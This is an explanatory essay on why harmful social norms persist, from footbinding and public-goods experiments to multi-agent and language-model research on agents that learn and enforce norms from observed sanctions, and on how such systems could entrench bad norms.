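# AI systems that learn and enforce community norms, and how they can entrench harmful ones

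## What a social norm is and why harmful ones persist

Social norms are a community's mostly unwritten rules about how to behave. Kelly, Westra and Setman (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on normative cognition, describe them as rules that mark out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for different people in different situations, and add that humans start to identify, adopt and enforce the norms around them from an early age. Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do something similar. They infer a community's rules from what its members do and punish, then help to enforce those rules, for instance by removing posts or ranking them lower. This is useful when the rule is good, but communities also get stuck with norms that hurt them, and a system that learns and enforces such a norm may make it harder for the community to abandon. Understanding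 how that could happen requires knowing why harmful norms persist when only people enforce them.

### Norms, sanctions and equilibria

A social norm is a shared rule of behaviour that people uphold through their expectations of each other and through sanctions. A sanction is any response that punishes or rewards a behaviour, such as a frown, a downvote or exclusion from the group.

Suppose colleagues in an office exchange presents every December, and anyone who brings nothing gets a hurt look or a joke at their expense. Most of them would rather keep their money and receive nothing, but each still buys a present because being the only person without one would be worse. This is an equilibrium, a pattern in which nobody does better by changing course alone, given what everybody else is doing. The term doesn't imply approval. An equilibrium is harmful if it wrongs some people or leaves the community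 worse off than an available alternative would, even though no one gains by abandoning it alone.

Even in a mild case such as holiday presents, it is unclear whether the norm is harmful. *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* (2020) uses them as an example of a custom that economists consider inefficient, then raises the possibility that following such a custom is an investment in social relations that later builds trust, which an outsider counting only the money would miss.

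### What people expect, and what they privately think

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri separates two kinds of expectation that support a norm. Empirical expectations are beliefs about what other people do, and normative expectations are beliefs about what other people think one ought to do. In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe people's preference for conforming to a social norm as conditional on both. An employee buys the December present because she expects her colleagues to bring one and to think that she should, and she may well stop if she loses either belief.

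Some regularities need only empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what other people do. A review of Bicchieri's *Norms in the Wild* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* gives the example of driving on the same side of the road as everyone else. Once a driver knows which side others use, she has no temptation to use the other, whatever anyone thinks she ought to do.

Private approval, meaning the employee's own opinion of the gift exchange, is separate from both expectations and is not one of the conditions that keep her buying. So a norm can hold among people who dislike it. In the extreme case, called pluralistic ignorance, most of them dislike it but wrongly believe that the others support it. This also makes a norm hard to recognise from outside. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, theorists who identify norms with recurrent behaviour alone,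 or with beliefs and expectations alone, only partly explain why people conform.

### How people come to punish the same things

Expectations explain why someone complies with a norm, but not why members of a group all punish the same behaviour, for example with hurt looks. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast treat this as the central problem. They argue that if a group can get its members to punish, and to punish the same acts, people will comply because they avoid what others predictably punish.

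Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, work this out with one seller and two buyers. Each buyer pays a price P in every period, and delivering the goods properly costs the seller c. The seller can sometimes save c by cheating one buyer. The buyers have no police to call; all they can do is stop buying for a period. The seller values next period's profit at a fraction δ of today's. Hadfield and Weingast look at the range in which

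δP/(1 + δ) < c < 2δP/(1 + 2δ).

In that range, a boycott deters the seller only if both buyers join it. For example, with a price of 100, a cost of 55 and δ = 0.9, cheating saves the seller 55. That is more than the 40.5 in discounted profit the seller loses if only the cheated buyer boycotts for a period, but less than the 81 lost if both do.

The second buyer therefore has to give up a purchase over a wrong done to someone else. To do that, the two buyers must agree on what counts as a wrong, but each has her own private view of what the seller promised. Hadfield and Weingast's solution is what later work calls a classification institution, which is whatever the group treats as the authority on which acts are punishable. The institution needs no power to enforce anything, because the buyers themselves punish the acts it labels as wrongs. Each buyer joins a boycott out of self-interest.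 If she sits out, the other buyer infers that collective punishment has collapsed, and nobody will boycott on her behalf next time.

A classification institution can be a court, a council of elders, or simply custom. When it is custom, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute on AI and democracy explains, the only way to learn the group's classifications is to watch which acts members avoid or punish, and perhaps to ask them. In the seller model, the order survives because each buyer expects to benefit from it and because the institution is open to new complaints. A legislature can announce that shops must now serve customers of all races, and after a period of adjustment people punish the refusals they used to accept. Harmful norms are harder to change when they rest on custom, because nobody can announce a change and have everyone believe that everyone else has heard.

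### Why punishment can hold up almost any rule

None of this requires the rule to be good. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson made this point in a 1992 paper on the evolution of cooperation, whose title adds "(or anything else)" after "cooperation".

In a simplified model, following a rule leaves each member worse off by c, and each of n neighbours punishes a violation with a sanction that leaves the violator worse off by p. Following the rule is the better choice whenever c < np. This condition doesn't include the rule's benefit to the group, so it is the same whether the rule requires members to share their food or to burn it.

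Punishing people takes effort. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that those who punish defectors provide a public good, which others can exploit by cooperating but leaving the punishment to them. One would expect the punishers to die out. Boyd and Richerson proposed a strategy in which people also punish those who fail to punish. A member will then punish as long as doing so is less of a burden than the penalty for looking away. Once nearly everyone complies, there are few violations left to punish, so maintaining the system takes little effort.

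This result shows that a foolish rule can persist once it is common. It does not explain how such a rule would become common, or imply that wasteful rules are as likely as useful ones.

### Footbinding

The best-known historical case is Chinese footbinding, which the political theorist Gerry Mackie examined in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996). He set out to explain why families crippled their daughters for a thousand years and then mostly stopped within a generation. When a girl was about six to eight, her family bent her four smaller toes under her foot, forced the sole towards the heel and kept the foot tightly bandaged day and night. Perhaps a tenth of girls died from it. In 1835, between 50 and 80 percent of women had bound feet, depending on the place.

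Mackie explains footbinding by the marriage market. Once men's families believed that a woman with natural feet would make an unfaithful wife, and women's families believed that no one would marry such a woman, each belief confirmed the other. A family that thought the practice cruel still had to choose between binding its daughter's feet and ruining her marriage prospects. The missionary Justus Doolittle reported in 1865 that some Chinese considered footbinding useless but felt obliged to conform for the sake of a proper marriage. Refusing a match worked as a sanction even if nobody intended it as a punishment.

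The Manchu rulers tried to abolish footbinding in 1665, with intimidating penalties, and failed entirely; an edict of 1847 also failed. In Hadfield and Weingast's terms, the throne had classified the act as wrong, but the families arranging marriages still relied on custom to classify it. According to Mackie, a pledge succeeded where these laws had failed. In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members promised neither to bind their daughters' feet nor to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons supplied the unbound daughters with husbands. Later societies copied the pledge and campaigned on the advantages of natural feet, until enough families had changed for the rest to gain by following them. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, 99 percent of women had bound feet in 1889, 94 percent in 1899 and none in 1919.

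Scholars dispute how much credit the pledges deserve. The anthropologist Hill Gates found that her survey respondents almost never remembered hearing any propaganda against footbinding. She found the practice most common where girls did work they could do with bound feet, such as household textile production, and argued that it declined as cheap factory goods displaced that work. Mackie replied that the two accounts complement each other, which seems about half right. Gates agreed that a proper marriage required bound feet and that the practice ended fast wherever it ended, so Mackie's account of what kept footbinding in place holds up fairly well against her evidence. Mackie's claim about what ended it looks much weaker, at least outside the cities and the elite.

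A survey that Mackie cites on female genital cutting shows the same trap more directly. In 1980 a researcher questioned 70 female and 40 male Somali university students. Sixty percent of the women and 58 percent of the men thought the practice should be abolished, yet 66 percent of the women and 50 percent of the men planned to have it done to their daughters. Anyone who inferred these students' values from their plans would have mistaken many opponents of the practice for supporters.

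Asking people about a practice can also fail to reveal its harm. Mackie describes interviews with Sudanese women who had undergone infibulation, the most severe form of genital cutting, which leaves only a tiny opening. The women called their urination "normal", but when the interviewer asked how long it took, they said about 15 minutes. Where every girl is cut before puberty, women have nothing to compare their experience with, so they don't know to report the harm.

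### A bad norm in the laboratory

Nobody can remove the punishment from a historical case to see what would have happened, but researchers can remove it in a laboratory. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink and colleagues (2017) did this with 232 students at Monash University in Melbourne, in 58 groups of four.

Abbink and colleagues adapted the public goods game, a standard experiment in which players choose how much of their money to put into a common pot that pays out equally to all. Normally the money in the pot is multiplied, so contributing benefits the group. Abbink and colleagues removed that benefit. In each of 20 rounds, each member of a four-person group received 30 units and could contribute up to 20. In one version, each unit contributed paid 0.25 to every member, so the group only got its money back. In the other, it paid 0.20 to every member,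 so the group lost 0.2 units for each unit contributed. Contributing nothing was best for the individual in both versions, and in the second it was also best for the group.

In half of the experiment, players could punish each other after seeing the contributions, by paying 1 unit to take 3 away from another player. The software reshuffled the players' labels every round, so players could not carry grudges from one round to the next.

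| Return per unit to each member | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (no gain to the group) | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.20 (loss to the group) | 0.7 | 3.4 |

Of the 116 players who could punish, 83 did so at least once, and most of the punishment went from high contributors to low ones. In the loss-making version, punishment left each player 10.8 units poorer over the whole game, not counting the cost of punishing. That loss is small next to the 600 units each player received, and a contribution of 3.4 out of a possible 20 is far from mass conformity. But players still spent money to pressure each other into contributions that lost money.

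To test whether a norm explained this, the researchers asked another 115 people to rate how appropriate each contribution was. They paid raters extra for matching the most common rating, so that raters would report what they thought others believed. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate. Among the 30 who first saw the record of a real loss-making game with punishment, those who saw more punishment rated contributing nothing as less appropriate (rank correlation −0.665). This is probably because people take punishment as evidence of what the rule is. But the group was small and the game histories also differed in other ways, so the correlation doesn't establish that seeing punishment caused the harsher ratings.

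The experiment does not prove the "anything else" in Boyd and Richerson's title, because the players did not invent an absurd rule. They seem to have brought a sensible rule about fairness or generosity with them and applied it where it did damage. Abbink and colleagues also concede that they cannot tell whether the players were following a social norm or a personal moral commitment that some would have kept whatever the others did. Still, good rules that have outlived the conditions in which they were useful are probably a more common problem than absurd ones.

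### Three ways for a norm to be bad

People call norms bad for quite different reasons, and the differences affect who would want to change them.

Some norms are arbitrary. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, so long as everyone agrees, and enforcing either does no harm. But an arbitrary norm can become worse than the alternative. Sweden drove on the left while the rest of continental Europe drove on the right, and accidents increased as international traffic grew. Swedes could not switch sides one by one, so the authorities had to switch the whole country at a fixed hour in September 1967. In Pakistan, where traffic keeps left, a religious party told the pious to drive on the right, but withdrew the decree within two weeks, after serious accidents.

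Other norms are inefficient for everyone. Mackie compares them to a theatre audience where every row is standing. Nobody sees better than if everyone sat down, but anyone who sits down alone sees nothing. Members of such a community share an interest in changing the norm and lack only a way to change it together.

A norm that is unjust to some people is harder to change than one that harms everyone, because others gain from it. Refusing to serve customers of another race was stable in many places, and the people it favoured had reasons to defend it. Announcing that everyone would be better off without the norm could not have ended it, because this was not true of the people who benefited.

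Real cases move between these categories. Mackie thinks that footbinding began as a way for emperors to control their many consorts, which served the emperors and hurt the women, and that it survived among ordinary couples, where it made both husband and wife worse off. That description leaves out that families made the choice for six-year-old girls, who lost the use of their feet.

In all of these cases the enforcers were people. To punish someone, they had to give up a little play money or endure an awkward moment at the office. They could get tired of enforcing the rule or ignore violations, and some of them privately doubted it. Pledge societies find their first members among such doubters. A machine that has learned the rule from past punishments can apply it to every case at very little cost, and it has no children whose marriage prospects depend on the rule. What changes when such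 a machine is used to enforce a norm?

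## How AI agents learn norms from sanctions

Programmers can write some of a community's rules into a machine by hand, but most of the rules are unwritten. Researchers have therefore tried to build agents (programs that observe their surroundings and choose actions) that learn rules roughly as a newcomer does. A newcomer notices whom others punish, works out what those people did, and avoids doing it. This ability is called normative competence.

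The Classifier Norm Model is an early and unusually clear example of agents learning norms from sanctions. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave each agent a classifier that predicts what the group would punish, and a built-in reward for punishing the same things. The agents start with no rule and behave at random, so any norm has to come out of what they happen to do and punish. They improve by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward.

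### A public record of punishment

The model starts from sanctioning opportunities, moments when one agent can punish another. Agents punish by "zapping", which means firing a beam at someone within range. Zapping counts as disapproval, and not zapping when given the opportunity counts as approval. For each opportunity, a record lists the two agents, what the potential punisher saw just beforehand, and whether it fired. Every agent has access to the whole record.

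Vinitsky and colleagues explain this with car horns. Any driver within earshot can honk at you, and each moment she doesn't counts as approval of your driving. They imagine dashboard cameras that send all these events to a shared database, which self-driving cars could use to learn each city's driving customs.

The potential punisher's view is a single image, which wouldn't normally reveal what another agent did a minute ago. The games therefore colour each agent according to its recent work: an agent that plants a red berry turns red, and one that eats can turn grey. The researchers compare this to seeing a child with chocolate on its face, where you can disapprove of the child stealing chocolate without having witnessed it.

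### Predicting punishment, then joining in

The classifier is a neural network that takes the image x and produces a number Ψ(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of how likely the group is to punish the agent in the image. Training adjusts the network to make the following quantity, called the cross-entropy loss, as small as possible:

L = −(1/M) Σ [z log Ψ(x) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(x))]

Here M is the number of sanctioning opportunities in the record, Σ adds up the bracket over all of them, and z is 1 if the agent zapped and 0 if it didn't, so only one of the two terms in the bracket counts for each event. If the agent zapped, the event adds about 0.11 to the sum when the classifier had put the chance of zapping at 0.9, and about 2.3 when it had put the chance at 0.1. Confident mistakes therefore add a lot to the sum, and training pushes the predictions towards what the group does.

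Zaps are rare, so Vinitsky and colleagues trained the classifier on batches of 32 zaps and 1,024 non-zaps and gave the two sets equal weight. As a result, a well-trained classifier will output more than 0.5 for any behaviour that the group punishes more often than average, even if the group usually lets it pass. Suppose agents zap at 3 percent of all opportunities, but at 5 percent when the other agent is grey. The classifier will then label grey agents as punishable, even though they go unpunished 95 percent of the time.

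A second formula gives the agents a reason to act on these predictions. It adds an amount Ω to the reward they earn in the game:

- Ω = +α if the agent punishes and Ψ(x) ≥ 0.5
- Ω = −β if the agent punishes and Ψ(x) < 0.5
- Ω = 0 if the agent doesn't punish

α is a bonus for punishing what the group punishes, and β is a penalty for punishing anything else. In the berry game described below, α was 0.2 and β was 0.4, while eating an ordinary berry gave a reward of 1.

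In Boyd and Richerson's model, people punish because others will punish them if they don't. Here, an agent that doesn't punish only misses a bonus, which the designers added as a motive to punish. The pledge against footbinding in effect punished families for following the norm. An agent that punished others for following a norm would lose 0.4 each time because of the penalty β.

### The berry game

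Vinitsky and colleagues tested the model in a small simulated world with 16 agents and 384 places where red, green or blue berries grow. Half of the agents get a reward of 2 for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half get 2 for green and 1 for any other. Agents can replant a spot in a different colour, but they get no reward for planting.

A colour grows faster the more spots it occupies. Under the game's growth formula, a field of one colour produces three times as many berries as a field with equal shares of all three. So the agents have to settle on a colour, and enough of them have to plant it even though each would do better by eating what others have planted. They can put pressure on each other by zapping. The first zap freezes its target for 25 time steps, and another soon afterwards takes away 10 points and removes the target from the game for a while.

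The researchers ran the game 20 times from different random starts and compared the results with those of agents that lacked the Classifier Norm Model. With the model, the most common colour covered more than half of the field on average, and the groups earned more, even after subtracting the harm that zaps did. They didn't zap noticeably more than the other groups, so the improvement must have come from whom they zapped. Agents who ate without planting, or who planted a minority colour, became more likely to be zapped than those who planted the dominant colour.

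In some runs the dominant colour was blue, which no agent preferred. Every agent gets a reward of 1 for a blue berry, whereas an all-red or all-green field would give an average of 1.5 per berry. These groups had settled into a harmful equilibrium, although they were still better off than with no norm at all. By the growth formula, an all-blue field yields more than twice as much reward as an evenly mixed one.

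### How an accident became a norm

Early in training, agents plant and zap more or less at random. In some runs they happen to plant slightly more blue than red or green. They also zap grey agents slightly more than blue ones, perhaps because a grey agent has just been eating and competes for the next berry. The classifier turns these small differences into a yes-or-no rule that grey is punishable and blue is not. The bonus now rewards agents for zapping grey neighbours, and the penalty discourages them from zapping blue ones. As the zaps concentrate on grey agents, the pattern in the record becomes clearer, the classifiers become more accurate, and more agents plant blue to avoid being zapped. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) calls this a runaway bandwagon effect.

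Nothing in this process compares blue with red. The agents do respond to their own rewards, but by the time they have learned enough for that to matter, the punishments already favour blue. Most of the change in planting happened in the first 100 million of about 500 million time steps of training.

Switching away from blue is hard even without the zaps. A field that is half blue and half red produces only half as many berries as a field of one colour. If agents eat whatever grows, those who like red gain from a switch to red only once it covers more than two thirds of the field. Those who like green never gain from that switch, because red and blue berries give them the same reward. So even when nobody in a group prefers blue, there may be no other colour that would benefit a majority.

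The blue norm wasn't perfectly stable, though. Vinitsky and colleagues saw the mostly blue fields drift slightly late in training, and suggest this may be because no agent prefers blue.

### Why the classifier had to stop learning

Once punishment has taught agents not to free-ride, the record gains hardly any new examples of free-riding and its punishment. A neural network that keeps training on such a record may lose what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. To avoid this, Vinitsky and colleagues froze the classifiers partway through training, after 100 million steps in the berry game and 50 million in a second game about cleaning up pollution, according to the paper's appendix.

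An experiment in the clean-up game tested whether freezing the classifiers was necessary. In this game, apples grow best if agents concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution, and cleaning both equally achieves nothing. Over ten runs with classifiers that never stopped learning, the groups' earnings rose sharply early on and then quickly fell.

Forgetting is one possible reason. Another is that agents still zap at random now and then, and once nearly everyone cooperates, those zaps mostly hit cooperators. The classifier would then learn to recommend punishing cooperation. The researchers could not establish which was responsible.

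Freezing fixes the problem by stopping the classifier from learning later changes in what the group punishes. The agents can still change their behaviour, but if they all began to punish something new, their classifiers would keep rewarding them for the old punishments and penalising them for the new ones. The timing of the freeze therefore affects which norm is preserved. Vinitsky and colleagues chose the moment based on when the classifier's accuracy had passed 0.9 in a trial run. That accuracy measures how well the classifier predicts punishments, which can be equally high for a blue norm or a red one.

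Continuous learning isn't necessarily the cure. In the clean-up game, it made the groups lose a useful norm. We don't know whether it would also have freed a group from a bad one, because the test measured only how much the groups earned. Operators of real moderation systems face a related choice when they decide how often to retrain those systems.

Vinitsky and colleagues also tested how much the public record mattered by training each agent's classifier only on the sanctions that agent had observed itself. These groups still earned more than groups without classifiers, but less than groups with the full record, probably because each agent had far fewer examples to learn from and formed a noisier idea of the norm. This suggests that pooling everyone's sanctions strengthens a norm. Pooling helped in the clean-up game, but the same mechanism could also strengthen harmful norms.

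### Writing the rule where everyone can see it

In the Classifier Norm Model, agents work out the rule from custom alone. *Altared Environments* adds a classification institution to a version of the berry game: an "altar" in the middle of the map that displays the approved colour. The experimenters set it to red. An agent gained a net 10 points for zapping a neighbour of any other colour and lost a net 10 for zapping a red one. A second condition kept the same rewards and penalties but had no altar, so agents could learn the rule only by trial and error. In a third condition, the punisher neither gained nor lost points by zapping.

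When zapping had no consequences for the punisher, the agents never agreed on a colour. With either the hidden rule or the altar, more than 95 percent of the field turned red. The groups with an altar earned the most. They also kept punishing free-riders after the field had turned red, while the groups with a hidden rule mostly stopped.

Whoever controls the altar decides the colour, which would otherwise be left to chance. Here the experimenters chose red although half of the agents preferred green, and the same payments would presumably have produced an all-blue field if they had chosen blue. In a community with several possible authorities, an agent also has to learn which one the group treats as authoritative. *Normative Modules* (2024) gives agents built on language models a component for doing this.

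In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents consider a set of explicit candidate rules and update the probability of each as they observe others' behavior. This approach uses neither the altar nor the opaque neural classifier, and people could presumably inspect an explicit rule more easily than a neural network. However, the experiments cover only how agents learn the rules, not what would motivate agents to enforce them.

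### What pointless rules are good for

Two sets of simulations give some reason for caution about designing machines to learn a community's rules and enforce only the useful ones, because rules that look pointless may still serve a purpose.

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anybody else. By this definition, speed limits are important rules and dress codes are silly ones, however much they mean to the people who follow them. Their main example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine foraging trips and used nine of the arrows, shooting most of their game with a shotgun. The one man who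 made extra-long arrows with bright feathers was an outsider, and the others mocked him. A robot that learned to make arrows by keeping only the steps that help an arrow fly would break the same rules he did.

To find out what silly rules might be for, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 members. Some members always punish violations they witness, and others never do. Members benefit from belonging to the group only if more than half of them are punishers. They can't see the true share, so they estimate it from experience, and they can leave for good if the group no longer seems worthwhile. Silly rules give members more chances to see whether bystanders will punish, but punishers lose a small part of their payoff each time they show that they are willing.

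When 60 percent of members were punishers and everyone was fairly sure of it, silly rules were only a burden, and groups with many of them shrank or collapsed more often as that burden grew. When the share was still 60 percent but members were very unsure of it, and punishing was only a small burden, about three quarters of the groups in which silly rules governed 90 percent of interactions survived for 250 time steps, with around 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilised. When only 40 percent of members were punishers, members were better off leaving, and groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. Silly rules that imposed little burden thus helped members find out whether enforcement still worked and act on it.

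### Practising on a harmless berry

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a different benefit in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). Groups of eight agents, drawn from a population of 12, gather berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 kinds of berry is poisonous. Starting 100 time steps after an agent eats it, every further berry is worth only 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it is very hard to tell which one caused the drop.

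The researchers compared three sets of rules. The first had no taboos, and an agent that zapped another lost 20 points while its target lost 35. The second made eating the poisonous berry taboo. An agent that ate one appeared to the others in a different colour, and any agent that zapped it gained 15 points. The third set added an identical taboo on a harmless berry.

Agents without taboos never learned to avoid the poison. Agents with the useful taboo, which punished eating it, did learn because the punishment came much sooner after the meal than the poison's effects. Their groups also earned more overall, even after the losses from punishment. Surprisingly, in the middle stages of training, groups that also had a silly taboo against eating a harmless berry earned more than groups with the useful taboo alone.

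Köster and colleagues attribute this to a difference between enforcing rules and following them. Agents use the same skills to enforce every taboo (spotting an offender, chasing it and aiming), but to comply they have to learn which berry each taboo forbids. The silly taboo produced more offenders early on, so agents got more practice at punishing, and once they punished reliably, everyone learned faster which berries to avoid. The researchers checked this by placing individual agents in an otherwise empty room with a single object. Agents from groups with the silly taboo were quicker to zap an offender and more reluctant to approach the poisonous berry.

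*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, also reports that some groups with only the useful taboo relapsed into zapping innocent agents, while no groups with both taboos did. The silly taboo tended to help more when the poison was harder to identify, though not consistently.

The experiment makes it rather easy for practice on one taboo to help with the other, because breaking either taboo changes an agent's colour in the same way and agents practise attacking anyone with that colour. Among people, skill at noticing breaches of a dress code may not help much with noticing fraud.

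### Should anyone remove a silly rule?

Both studies compared groups that lived under different rules from the beginning, so they offer only indirect evidence about what happens when a group loses a silly rule it already has. In the berry experiment, the advantage disappeared late in training, which suggests that the harmless taboo was no longer needed once agents knew how to punish. In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, silly rules were useless to a confident group but valuable to one whose confidence had been shaken. A pointless rule may be like a fire drill, which wastes time on most days but teaches people a response and shows whether the alarm works. Removing one such rule probably does little harm, but removing all of them at once could leave a community with few ways to tell whether its important rules still hold.

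This doesn't justify keeping harmful norms. Footbinding, which cripples people, isn't a silly rule by the definition above, and a community can practise enforcement on a harmless dress code instead.

A machine that dropped every rule without a visible purpose could well also drop an important one, mistaking it for a silly one. Köster and colleagues mention a custom in parts of Latin America of adding a handful of ash to the pot when cooking maize. People there generally can't explain it except as tradition, but the ash lets the body absorb more niacin, which helps prevent pellagra, a disease that can kill.

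Silly rules might lose their benefits when machines enforce them. When a bystander objects to a breach of the dress code, onlookers learn that people still care enough to object, which they can't learn from an automatic software warning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether rules that robots enforce would lose their value as signals, and leave the question to future research. If so, harmful norms that robots enforce would lose that value too, and members would find it harder to notice that their neighbours had stopped believing in one.

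### From grid worlds to human communities

Simulations allow experiments that nobody could run on a real community. Vinitsky and colleagues could replay the same society 20 times, switch off the motive to punish, or hide the public record. The blue fields in their simulation show that agents who learn norms from sanctions can lock themselves into a norm that none of them prefers. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns more broadly that norms that emerge among AI agents may be inefficient, unstable or unjust, depending on feedback and starting conditions.

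These simulations don't show how often this would happen among people. The number of blue runs depends on rewards and growth rates that the designers picked, and Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in another game their agents might end up with only harmful or deeply unfair norms. The groups are also tiny. Köster and colleagues say that 12 agents are too few to reflect a human society, and that their results do not prove that silly rules evolved because of the benefits they found.

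People can escape bad norms by talking, making promises or founding pledge societies. The agents can't do any of these, so the games may exaggerate how hard it is to abandon a norm. But the games may also understate the difficulty, because no agent benefits from blue, whereas many unjust norms have beneficiaries who defend them. Every group consists only of machines, and none of the experiments adds a norm-learning machine to a community of people, which is the case that matters most for entrenchment.

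The assumption that transfers worst to people is probably that an agent approves of whatever it could have punished but didn't. This does no harm in the berry game, because the agents have no opinions to conceal. But someone who stays quiet while colleagues mock the man who brought no December present may agree with them or may be afraid of being next. The record of sanctions would look the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the members want the rule. Newer tests such as *NormGym* (2026), in which a newcomer has to infer a community's hidden norm from its members' behaviour and public sanctions, likewise measure how well an agent learns what a group punishes.

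## How a learner can mistake habit or pressure for a shared rule

Suppose a new employee joins an office where colleagues exchange presents every December. Everyone uses brown wrapping paper because the shop downstairs sells no other kind. One man brings nothing, and the others make jokes about him. The new employee could misread this in several ways. She might decide that brown paper is compulsory. She might ignore the jokes because they weren't about her, and discover that presents are expected only when she brings none. Or she might correctly infer that everyone is expected to bring a present, but wrongly assume that her colleagues want this rule.

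A machine that infers norms by watching can make the same mistakes. In two experiments from late 2026, language models treated habits as rules and made little use of what happened to others. There is older evidence from sociology that punishment can misrepresent what people want.

### Copying quirks along with the rule

Language models have been trained on text about most human customs, so a model could pass a test of familiar norms by recalling them rather than learning them. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using 48 arbitrary norms that a model is unlikely to have seen before. One norm requires a star symbol in every message, another requires messages to be under 30 words, and another replaces "and" with the made-up word "drendal".

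In the experiment, a newcomer discusses hard multiple-choice questions with two established agents that know the norm. The newcomer runs on Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, and gets more answers right if it can read the others' reasoning. The established agents share their reasoning only when the newcomer's latest message follows the norm. Otherwise they reply "No response." and never explain why. Over 50 questions, with three rounds of discussion each, the newcomer goes from mostly watching to mostly taking part.

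A newcomer that only remembered its last ten debates rarely followed the norm, even when the researchers ran it on a much stronger Claude Sonnet model, so they added a separate "normative module" that analyzes past debates and rewrites the newcomer's messages to fit the norm. Messages followed the norm an average of 68.5 percent of the time with Google's Gemma 4 31B in the module, 35.8 percent with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and 34.5 percent with OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano. Some of the variation had little to do with how hard the rule was. One module running on Qwen3 8B followed a rule to open messages with the made-up word "gramblix" 62 percent of the time, but followed the equivalent rule for "zorbax" less than 2 percent of the time.

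Wynn and colleagues then gave individual established agents harmless quirks, such as a favourite word or symbol, which the group didn't enforce. The newcomers copied these too. The better they followed the norm, the more they copied the quirks, and many copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. In one run, the norm required a lightning-bolt symbol, but the module's written description of the rule also listed a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish" as requirements. In another, the norm required a star, but the module inferred that every message had to contain "velmish" and left out the star.

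Some of this copying came from instructions rather than bad inference. One module was instructed to make the newcomer's message consistent with the patterns in the transcripts, and a quirk is such a pattern. The modules that also took account of refusals are a fairer test, and they still copied quirks, though fewer.

The researchers also tested quirks that used up limited message space. They capped messages at 200 words, told the newcomer and its module about the cap, and gave the established agents habits such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. A learner that knew which behaviour mattered would have skipped the sonnet. But accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model, and Gemma 4 31B lost more than half of both. Wynn and colleagues infer that the copying continued, and point out that the heaviest copiers had the largest drops. They are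 probably right, although a transcript full of sonnets might also make the real rule harder to find. Preschool children, by contrast, copy pointless actions less when copying has a downside.

A newcomer who mistakes a habit for a rule and adds an unnecessary star to a message does no harm. But if a system makes the same mistake and enforces the rule, it punishes people for leaving out the star, which nobody in the community had thought of punishing.

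Better inference could fix this. The transcripts contained the evidence, since an agent without its colleague's quirk still got full replies. Wynn and colleagues suggest building systems that check whether a message would have drawn a sanction without a particular feature. That check is harder when everybody shares the habit, as with the brown paper, because the learner has to wait for someone to break the habit or break it itself and see what happens.

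### Learning little from what happens to others

In *NormGym*, the newcomer moves around a simulated café with five to nine other agents. The hidden norm is one of 50, such as leaving only by the left door, moving only on even-numbered turns or queueing in a zigzag. Anyone who breaks it gets a red X that everybody can see. The newcomer has 200 steps to watch, act and keep revising a written guess at the norm. It must then use its final guess to complete two goals in situations where the shortest route breaks the norm.

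The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which the newcomer completed both goals without a violation, first in the same café and then in a new setting such as a bank or library.

| Newcomer | Same café | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B (best of four small models) | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 |
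| Humans (best result for each norm) | 88.0 | 88.0 |

The human figures show that people can solve most of the tasks, but they don't measure how well an average person does. GPT-5.6 Sol's jump in performance when the researchers told it the norm is more informative, because it shows that the model could follow most of the norms but often couldn't work them out.

To see why, the researchers tracked how the models' guesses changed after different events. The guesses improved most after a model's own violations, less after it saw another agent break the norm, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. Between steps 40 and 96, it saw other agents make 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without drawing a red X, but it revised its guess only when it received an X itself. Human players mostly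 reported relying on what happened to others, or on that and their own violations equally.

This weakness could matter a great deal when a norm is harmful. The first visible sign that support for a rule is weakening is often that people break it and nobody objects. A system that pays little attention to unpunished violations would probably keep treating the norm as binding after the community had begun to drop it.

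Training helped only a little. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' moves broke a norm. Its average accuracy on these two exercises rose from 39.7 to 70.2 percent for norms it hadn't seen in training. In the full test, its success rate rose from 0 to 13.7 percent, and it still barely revised its guesses after watching others.

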